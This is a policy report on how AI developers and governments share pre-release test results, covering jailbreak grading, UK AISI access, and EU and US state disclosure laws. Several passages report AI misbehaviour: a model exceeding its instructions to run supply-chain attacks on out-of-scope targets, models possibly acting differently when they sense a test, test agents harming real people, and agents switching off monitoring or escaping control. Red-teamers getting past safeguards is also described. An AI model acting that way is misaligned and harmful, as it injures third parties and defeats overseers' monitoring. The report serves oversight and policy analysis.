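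The scale lets developers share how serious a jailbreak is without sharing the technique. A developer could tell competitors and foreign governments that testers had found a broad CJS-3 jailbreak, and roughly which attacks it enabled. Under the rules described above, that summary should not ordinarily need an export licence. The discoverability axis also reflects the risk of wider sharing, since a technique becomes more serious as more people learn how to use it.

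The Frontier Model Forum, which brought OpenAI into the work, published its own first version in November 2026. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that it resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use for software flaws, and grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes it as covering attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards, so a jailbreak that produced instructions for growing a virus would need another scale. Commerce has not publicly committed to consulting the ratings before it restricts a model again.

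## Early access for governments abroad and the US request about Britain

Foreign governments can test an American model before its release only if the company consents, and the June suspension showed that the US government can obstruct such testing. Britain has had more early access than any other foreign government. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, although no British law requires them to cooperate. In September 2026 the US government reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models first.

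### How the British institute gets access

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023. In its announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government promised that the institute would test new types of frontier AI "before and after they are released". Leading developers endorsed government testing at a summit at Bletchley Park that month, and by February 2024 UK AISI reported that pre-release tests had begun. But in April Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not yet handed over unreleased models.

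Access depends on agreements with individual companies, and the government does not appear to have published the terms on testing. OpenAI and Anthropic described parts of the work in September 2025. OpenAI had given the British testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models that would not refuse requests, and internal policy guidance. Anthropic had let British and American testers attack several versions of its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous questions and answers. It had also shown them the classifiers' scores, so they could see how close a failed attack came to succeeding.

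The testers send their findings straight to the developer, often while the tests are still running. OpenAI said UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that these reports led to engineering fixes and better-trained classifiers. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards after government testers found a jailbreak that worked on almost any request. The developer still decides whether to release the model, because UK AISI is not a regulator.

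UK AISI writes its own public reports. In 2024 it said it would publish selected results but keep its detailed methods confidential and withhold proprietary or security-related information. Its first published results, that May, identified the models only by colour. It has since named them, but the government doesn't routinely disclose which models the institute receives. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when an MP asked about access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on testing. Five months later, another minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had received both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If ministers disclose access only when it reflects well on them, Parliament may not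 learn which models the institute did not receive.

British law protects much of what a developer hands over. Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, a public body does not have to release information it obtained from someone else if disclosure would be an actionable breach of confidence. If a developer privately gave UK AISI the 62% biology score from the earlier example, this exemption would probably cover it. Like the American exemption, it would be less likely to apply if UK AISI had produced the score itself. Officials could then rely on exemptions for commercial interests or national security, but would have to weigh them against the public interest in disclosure. Information that comes from or relates to the intelligence agency GCHQ is exempt without that weighing. GCHQ includes the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps UK AISI with some of its tests.

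### What UK AISI found and when it published

UK AISI and its American counterpart agreed in April 2024 to test models together and share access to them. Later that year they published joint evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, after the models had launched. Staff from both institutes had tested the models and given the developers their findings before release.

| Model | Release | Publication of results | Main result |
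|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 22 October 2024 | 28 days later | Solved 32.5% of 40 public hacking challenges in the US tests; best comparison model, 35% |
| OpenAI o1 | 5 December 2024 | 13 days later | Solved 45% of the same challenges; best comparison model, 35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | From 3 September 2026, to selected customers | 25 days later | Completed an unauthorised simulated attack in 29.2% of runs; GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.3% |

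The 2024 results showed no sign of a sudden leap in hacking ability, but the testers got round Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases. The second finding mattered more to a developer about to launch, who could still add protections. The institutes published scores and outlined their methods, but the British team did not publish the hacking tasks it had written privately. The institutes also warned that their time had been limited and that their results did not establish whether either model was safe.

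UK AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would exceed its instructions. The testers switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks and placed the model in a simulation. In 29.2% of runs, it completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the permitted scope, planting harmful code in software that others rely on. The older GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

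UK AISI thought the experiment's main weakness was that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently because of it. The percentage is therefore a poor estimate of how often customers would see such behaviour, especially since OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to stop it. The comparison with older models is more informative. Help Net Security reported the findings but did not mention any change OpenAI made because of them before launch.

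On 1 December the institute published a more alarming result from tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had spent five months building. The network had strong defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the research part of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Other reports quote five hours, but that was a much faster run, which cost about $50.

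Several conditions made the attack easier. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, one important Windows protection was off, and an error in the network's router gave the models a better starting position than intended. UK AISI still called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That could be true despite the easier conditions, because better software tools or a human assistant could have made the models more effective. The NCSC said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

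Zero Energy also shows how a government can use a test result without publishing instructions for an attack. UK AISI gave the prime minister the findings before publication, and the NCSC advised organisations to reconsider their defences and disconnect systems that don't need the internet. OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. But this advice reached the public about two weeks after the model's release.

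### Access for other governments

UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing when the company announced the model in April 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). UK AISI published its findings six days after the announcement. Anthropic had decided not to release the model to the public, so without those findings outsiders would have depended largely on the company's own description of it.

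The European Commission agreed with Anthropic on access to Mythos around 1 June, well after Britain had published its results. The Commission has legal powers over developers that UK AISI lacks, but Britain got access sooner by asking. In May, UK AISI and Microsoft agreed to work together on evaluating high-risk capabilities, testing safeguards and studying how society can withstand AI risks.

Most other governments receive findings or research advice, not unreleased models. In February 2025, a British minister said the institute's research would be shared with allies, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025). A May 2026 agreement with Australia's institute also covers research findings and good practice in testing. Such findings can warn an ally about a danger, but the ally can't use them to check whether the test missed something that matters for its own languages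 or computer systems.

Nine countries and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its members included Britain, the United States, Canada, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. It later changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its joint exercises have mainly examined how to test models, and none appears to have used an unreleased model.

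The British, American and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published four months earlier. They tested academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model made up facts that were not in a text it was given. Small differences in how each institute set up the same test could change the results.

The network next tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. Automatic graders sometimes disagreed with human reviewers about whether an answer was harmful, so two countries could report different safety scores for the same answers.

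In July 2025 the network published an exercise on AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The participants used open and closed models to improve their methods, not to rank the models. Agents are harder to compare because they take many steps and can fail for reasons unrelated to their ability, such as a broken tool or a limit on computation. UK AISI later reported that raising the computation limit changed how capable models appeared.

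The number of attempts can matter just as much. If a model has a 40% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. An institute that allowed one attempt and another that allowed three could therefore report very different scores for the same model. Governments that exchange scores also need to exchange these settings, which are rarely sensitive.

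Published models suit joint exercises because every institute can run the same copy. With an unreleased model, the developer would have to approve each recipient, and the model might change before all the institutes had finished. The network's work on methods still helps with testing before release because it lets one government interpret another's result without repeating the test.

### What Washington asked for

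Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in early September 2026 without giving it to UK AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that it had not received the model. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had it. He added that UK AISI still received other leading models early and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

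Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, which relays the story, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

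Politico relied on that official and another person familiar with the matter, both unnamed. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Some parts of the story have stronger evidence than others.

| Claim | Best public evidence | Official confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| The US government asked the companies to wait | Politico's two unnamed sources | An unnamed British official; no named US official |
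| The cyber director's office made the request | Politico | None known |
| UK AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 before release | De Zoete's letter | Yes, from UK AISI |
| Anthropic withheld it because of the request | The timing and the company's limits on access | None known |
| The US government withdrew the request | The Telegraph | British confirmation of continued access; no known US confirmation |

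Anthropic appeared to comply with the request, but it may have had other reasons for restricting access. Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the government to extend access to more American and foreign partners. Mythos 5 had returned in June for selected US organisations only, so the company may have been continuing an existing restriction. There is less evidence about OpenAI, which had already given GPT-6 Astra to the British testers.

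That earlier access also means that the word "ban", which some news reports used, is misleading. UK AISI could have tested GPT-6 Astra after American agencies did, which would be consistent with the official's description of the policy. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, but de Zoete's letter confirms this only for Mythos 5.1.

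No published report mentions a statute, a written order or a penalty behind the request. It resembles the voluntary head start for US officials in the June executive order. That order's framework might explain how it treats foreign agencies, but the framework remains secret. The administration could have tried to use export controls, as the Commerce Department had in June, but none of the reports mentions a licence requirement. The companies still had reason to take the request seriously. Enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, citing Politico, reports that they had to choose between withholding models from a long-standing partner and risking the White House's displeasure.

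The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position after lobbying by Narayan. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about the report, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, in his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan said the British government had worked with Washington and the companies "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, as quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He confirmed the outcome Britain wanted, but not the terms on which Washington had agreed to it.

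Narayan said UK AISI was already testing Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model available only to a vetted group. The pre-release test of GPT-6.2 Astra in the following weeks is better evidence that UK AISI still had early access, because that model's developer had received the US request. The test doesn't show whether US agencies tested the model first. No one has publicly confirmed that UK AISI has since received Mythos 5.1.

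Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. His caution was sensible, because neither government has published a commitment that would prevent the US from making the same request about the next model.

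### Should one government go first?

An unreleased model that can find serious software flaws would be dangerous if copied, and each additional tester makes its weights, answers or test results more likely to leak. A single government can also coordinate repairs before the flaws become widely known. If the developer is American, American agencies have a particular claim to test first, because they can work with the developer under domestic law and may know which American systems are most exposed.

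UK AISI's record partly supports these concerns. In August it disclosed in its *Incident Report* that AI agents with internet access had acted against real people and organisations during a cyber test. OpenAI said two of the 19 events involved its GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring. It had resumed most testing by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). No official is known to have cited the incident as a reason for the American request. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents in their own tests, so the incident is a stronger argument for common security rules than for excluding British testers.

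The first argument for parallel access is that government testers can make mistakes, such as choosing an unsuitable task, giving a model too little computing time or missing an unexpected behaviour. UK AISI has its own test networks and private tasks and several years of practice, so it can catch mistakes that a second run of the American tests would repeat. Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister who created the institute, told The Star that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". A government that wants its own AI industry to succeed has a weaker form of the same conflict of interest, and an ally's tests provide some protection against it.

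Allies will also face the consequences of release. The Jakarta Post reports that recent AI-assisted cyberattacks targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Britain can't prepare fully by waiting for an American summary, because its hospitals and ministries have their own systems and weaknesses. In two British government pilots, frontier AI helped find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities. The pilots show that access to a capable model is useful for more than scoring it, though they don't prove that defenders need unreleased models.

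Either arrangement can be faster. A developer that deals with one government has fewer meetings and secrecy agreements to arrange. But suppose American testers use the full 30 days allowed in the June order and British testers need 20 days. Testing would take 50 days in sequence but only 30 in parallel. If the company planned to launch after 40 days, British testers who had to wait for the Americans to finish would get only half the time they need. They would also have less chance of getting a fault fixed, because the company would already have prepared its launch.

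A short American head start could be justified for a model with exceptional hacking abilities if the head start has a fixed end and leaves allied testers enough time to examine the model before public release. The case for an indefinite delay is weak. If attackers cannot yet use the model, waiting a few days does an ally little harm, but launching it before the ally has tested it exposes both countries to attacks. During the wait, American agencies could tell UK AISI which dangers they had tested for, what settings they had used and whether the model had crossed a threshold. UK AISI could then prepare tests for whatever the Americans had left out, without first receiving the model or any working attack.

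## Disclosure laws in the European Union and US states

Foreign governments still need a developer's consent for early access, but the law now requires some disclosure. The EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) require developers to report on the dangers of their most capable models, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Most of these reports are due on the day of release. Developers mostly decide for themselves what to share in the weeks and months before, when others could still influence the launch.

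### The European model report

The AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. It presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10^25 computing operations. According to METR's comparison of disclosure laws, updated in July 2026, the European Commission's AI Office can exempt a model above this threshold or include one below it. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

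*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) details what to report. Developers can choose to sign its chapter on safety and security, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have. Meta declined, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act. Signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

For each model, a signatory gives the AI Office a report that includes:

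- its reasons for considering the risks acceptable;
- all evaluation results relevant to those risks, with the methods, the scoring and any comparison with human performance;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- its safeguards and security measures, and the known limits of the safeguards;
- available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow;
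- a general description of how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

This is considerably more than developers put in a system card. Competition law would make the last item risky to share with a rival.

The full report is due by the time the developer places the model on the EU market. The developer may take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith and the developer promptly sends an interim report explaining why the risks are acceptable. For a launch on Monday 1 March 2027, the developer could submit the test results as late as 22 March. In 2025, critics said Google was late in publishing its first public model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which appeared 16 business days after the model's release.

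The AI Office does learn earlier that a powerful model is coming. Under the Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the computing threshold. Signatories also submit their safety frameworks, which estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level reached by any of their existing models. But a developer can launch without the Commission's approval, and no rule gives officials a fixed period to examine the results before launch.

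Signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

### Secrecy and enforcement in the EU

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. In particular, it protects trade secrets, source code and national security interests. Officials may request only data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it adequately, so a compulsory report could reach an allied government that the developer never briefed.

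Anyone in the EU can request documents from its institutions under a 2001 regulation. The institutions must refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. The US exemption for confidential business information has no such public interest test, so this information is slightly less certain to stay secret in the EU.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incorrect or misleading answers. The Commission did not yet have these powers when it agreed with Anthropic on access to Mythos in June. If a similar negotiation failed now,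 it could formally order access, provided the Act covered the model.

### What California requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. It has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large" developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

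A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escape control.

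Letting a third party use a model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so a developer can let CAISI, UK AISI or METR test an unreleased model without having to publish anything. Giving it to selected customers for their own work does count, even if the model isn't yet available to the public. This rule would have settled the 2025 dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google would have had to publish a report on the day the "experimental" version appeared, if the model exceeded the computing threshold.

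SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The final law keeps the summaries confidential and exempts them from public-records requests. California may therefore receive a warning months before a release, but it can't count on one, because the developer may not have assessed the model when its next summary is due.

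A developer must separately report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the definition requires actual harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. An ordinary jailbreak that testers find before launch is therefore not reportable, and it is debatable whether even the Hugging Face attack was reportable.

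Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The rule applies beyond compulsory reports, so a misleading voluntary briefing to a competitor or a foreign ministry could break it. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt, which should protect a developer whose early result turns out to be wrong, if it called the result preliminary when sharing it.

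Large developers that make false statements, omit required reports or violate their own frameworks face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Lawmakers reduced this maximum from $10 million, according to the Assembly analysis. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

### New York, Illinois and federal law

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely follow California's law. The table is based mainly on METR's comparison.

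| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 training operations; revenue above $500 million for most duties | Same | Same |
| What developers disclose | Safety framework, release report, internal-use summaries, incidents | Same, with a more detailed framework | Same, plus yearly audits |
| To whom | The public; Office of Emergency Services | The public; Department of Financial Services | The public; emergency management agency; attorney general |
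| When | By release; internal use usually quarterly; incidents within 15 days | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours | As in New York; audit findings within 30 days of the auditor's report |
| What they may withhold | Trade secrets; matters of cybersecurity, public safety or national security; anything another law protects | Broadly similar | Broadly similar, including in published audits |
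| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check compliance with its law and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois will address this weakness by having an independent auditor check whether a developer followed its framework and published the required reports. The auditor will not judge whether the model is safe, so a developer could pass by carefully following a weak framework.

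No federal statute or court ruling appears to have overridden these state laws by mid-November 2026. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft legislation that would override some of them. The executive order can't override state laws by itself, since that takes an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit.

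SB 53 defers to federal authority in two less obvious ways. California may accept an incident report made under an equivalent federal rule in place of the one the act requires. The act also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A secrecy clause in a testing agreement with CAISI or the National Security Agency might therefore prevent a developer from publishing a test result that the act would otherwise require it to disclose. Few outsiders could spot such a conflict, because the agreements are largely secret.

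### Redaction rules as a test of sensitivity

California's grounds for redaction come close to a legal definition of sensitive test information. A developer may remove information when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. As far as those concerns permit, it must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

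These grounds largely match the five grounds of sensitivity described at the start of this report. Information hazards come under public safety, and personal data under other laws. The cybersecurity ground protects only the developer's own systems, so an unpatched flaw that a model found in someone else's software would have to come under public safety. Embarrassment, fear of lawsuits and unfinished analysis do not qualify. A developer can apply the same standard to a voluntary disclosure by asking whether it could honestly write the explanation that the statute requires. If not, the information is probably not sensitive.

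European rules let developers withhold more from the public than from the AI Office. The AI Office receives the model report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. Developers may also remove "sensitive commercial information" from the public summary. That term seems broader than trade secrets and could cover a launch plan or an unflattering comparison with a rival.

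The biology test from the earlier example, in which an unreleased model correctly answered 62% of 200 private questions, shows how much EU and US state disclosure laws differ.

| Information | Report to the EU AI Office | California's public report | Ground for withholding it from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the test took place | Yes | Yes, in summary | None |
| Whether the model crossed the danger threshold | Yes | Yes | Public safety, in rare cases |
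| The 62% score | Yes | Perhaps; a summary of the result may be enough | Hard to justify once the model is on sale |
| The method | Yes, in detail | No | Trade secrets or public safety, for the techniques that raised the score |
| Questions and answers | At least five random samples | No | Public safety |

The random samples could give the AI Office hazardous material. If the developer draws five of the 200 answers at random, the chance that at least one is correct is over 99%. Sending some answers to Brussels might require a US export licence. The Code does not name US export controls, but they may count as national security laws under it, in which case the developer could redact those answers.

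The redaction test works less well for information that no law requires. Because California requires only summaries, a developer can leave out the score and the method without redacting anything or explaining why. In addition, the test concerns publication, but a developer can voluntarily share information with only some parties, for example by sending a jailbreak only to affected competitors.

### The first year of SB 53

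SB 53 grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examined how the state was putting that approach into practice. Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks before lawmakers commit to stricter rules. A year after the law passed, important choices were still open, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

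Some contributors to the Carnegie report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or California's Office of Emergency Services, so they know the subject well but are not entirely independent. From 1 January 2027, California must publish anonymised figures on incidents and employee reports. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many warnings the state received or whether any of them changed a release.

The most specific public complaint came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, in September 2026. It accused OpenAI of at least three violations, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian article based on a Fortune report. In May OpenAI had published a framework under which it would rate every new model's risk from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas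 Project found no such ratings in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said its older policy, the Preparedness Framework, remained the basis for managing severe risks, and that the May document explained how its practices met regulatory requirements. This is a reasonable answer for cyberattacks, since OpenAI publicly rated Astra "critical" under the older policy. It is weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says OpenAI doesn't assess separately under that policy. SB 53 requires developers to summarize the results of assessments under their frameworks, and a promised risk level looks like such a result. The attorney general is not known to have taken up the complaint, and no court has ruled on it.

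The episode shows that SB 53 makes developers' promises easier for outsiders to check. The Midas Project could compare two published documents and identify a specific gap, whereas Wang and colleagues, who studied the White House pledges, often had to interpret a promise before they could score it. But the law also gives developers a reason to promise less in future frameworks, because breaking a specific promise can lead to a penalty.

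### Whether mandates help voluntary sharing

A legal duty to disclose test results can reduce the disadvantage of publishing them. Before 2026, a developer that published a worrying result risked looking worse than competitors that published nothing. California now requires every large developer to summarise its results, and the duty depends on computing power and revenue, not on whether the company considers its model important. In 2025, OpenAI explained that it had omitted a system card for GPT-4.1 because it was not a frontier model. Whether that explanation would hold today depends mainly on how much computation went into training the model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

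Laws can also encourage a common format. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines requirements from the European Code and SB 53 in one document for a hypothetical developer. OpenAI's May framework uses the same four risk categories as the Code. If several companies report on the same categories, competitors and governments can compare their results more easily, including voluntarily shared ones.

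Under the European Code, some voluntary warnings can create legal duties for the companies that receive them. A signatory must update its model report if a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model gives it good reason to doubt its own risk assessment. If one member of the Frontier Model Forum told the others that its unreleased model had disabled the monitoring in a test, a recipient with a similar model might have to reassess that model and inform the AI Office. This makes the warning more useful for safety, but it might also make a company's lawyers reluctant to receive it.

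California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, is the strongest evidence that mandates and enforcement could discourage openness. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), Bonta says in the complaint that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also cites two OpenAI publications. One disclosed that internal agents could switch off monitoring, and the other found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

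It is unclear how much the lawsuit should discourage companies from sharing test results, although a cautious lawyer could conclude that OpenAI supplied much of the case against itself. Public accounts do not make clear whether OpenAI volunteered the figure of 80 or gave it in response to the investigative subpoena that Bonta's office served in October. Bonta also objects to reassuring statements that he considers deceptive, and to a lack of transparency. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because of how OpenAI chose to test, an accusation that silence about the tests would not have answered.

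The two reported claims rely on the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not on the penalties in SB 53. Bonta wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total at most $200,000 per defendant, so an order to change OpenAI's practices or give up profits would matter far more. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. No court has decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

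SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests, but does not bar their use as evidence against developers. For early warnings, California could copy the limit on regulatory use in the federal cybersecurity law of 2015, while keeping its power to punish false statements and failures to report.

There is little evidence so far that developers have responded to SB 53 by doing only the minimum. Ten months or more after the law took effect, Anthropic gave METR employee-level access, and OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research and others. SB 53 required neither step. Both followed serious incidents and public pressure, so the law may have had little to do with them, but it did not prevent them. Both companies made their commitments before California sued, so any effect of the lawsuit would show only in later disclosures.

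### Personal data in test records

The records behind a model's test score often contain personal data, even though the score itself does not. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis to share these records. The purpose of sharing must be compatible with the purpose for which the company collected them, and the company may share only the data needed for it. The rules are strictest for sensitive data, such as health information. Fines for serious violations can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

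Replacing names with codes does not always take records outside the GDPR. In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), an EU banking authority had sent a consulting firm coded comments from shareholders and creditors. The Court of Justice held that such data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient that cannot reasonably identify the people behind them. They remained personal data for the authority, which held the key to the codes and should have told the shareholders and creditors in advance who might receive their comments.

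A developer could apply this ruling to its red-teaming logs by telling testers at the outset that evaluators or competitors might see coded records, keeping the key to itself and removing identifying remarks from the text. If a recipient could still recognise a specialist tester from what remained, the logs would be personal data for that recipient too.

If the records remain personal data, sending them from the EU to the United States needs a further safeguard. The recipient can join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, or the two companies can use standard contract terms that the Commission has approved. California's privacy law also protects employees and contractors, but it excludes data from which a company has properly removed identifying details.

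Data protection rules restrict sharing raw logs much more than sharing findings. A developer can nearly always describe a jailbreak and its success rate without identifying who discovered it, so it cannot reasonably cite those rules as a reason to withhold the result.

### Trade secrets and trade agreements

Limits on what governments may demand also affect developers, but they rarely stop developers from sharing their own information. xAI sued California on 29 December 2025 over a separate law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Mondaq's *California's GenAI Data Training Compliance Law AB 2013* reports that xAI argues the law forces companies to disclose proprietary datasets. The same argument would be much weaker against SB 53, which requires information mainly about risks and lets developers redact trade secrets.

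In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court considered health and safety tests that Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency to sell its pesticides. The Court held that trade secrets in the data were property, and that the government could owe compensation if it disclosed them after promising secrecy. But a company could not claim compensation if the law had warned it about possible disclosure before it submitted its data in return for permission to sell. The ruling suggests that states can require safety disclosures if they announce the terms in advance, though pesticides needed a government licence and AI models do not.

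The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, requires member countries to protect undisclosed information. Under Article 39, owners of commercially valuable secret information can prevent others from dishonestly acquiring, using or disclosing it "without their consent". A developer that chooses to share its own test results has consented, so Article 39 does not restrict the sharing. The article also has a rule on test data that companies must submit to governments, but it covers only medicines and agricultural chemicals that contain new chemical entities, and there is no equivalent rule for AI test results.

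Under Article 39, information loses protection once it is generally known among people who normally deal with that kind of information, so a developer that publishes a test method forfeits its protection. A confidentiality agreement normally preserves protection, but frontier AI has so few developers that a method could arguably become "generally known" in the field once all the main competitors had received it.

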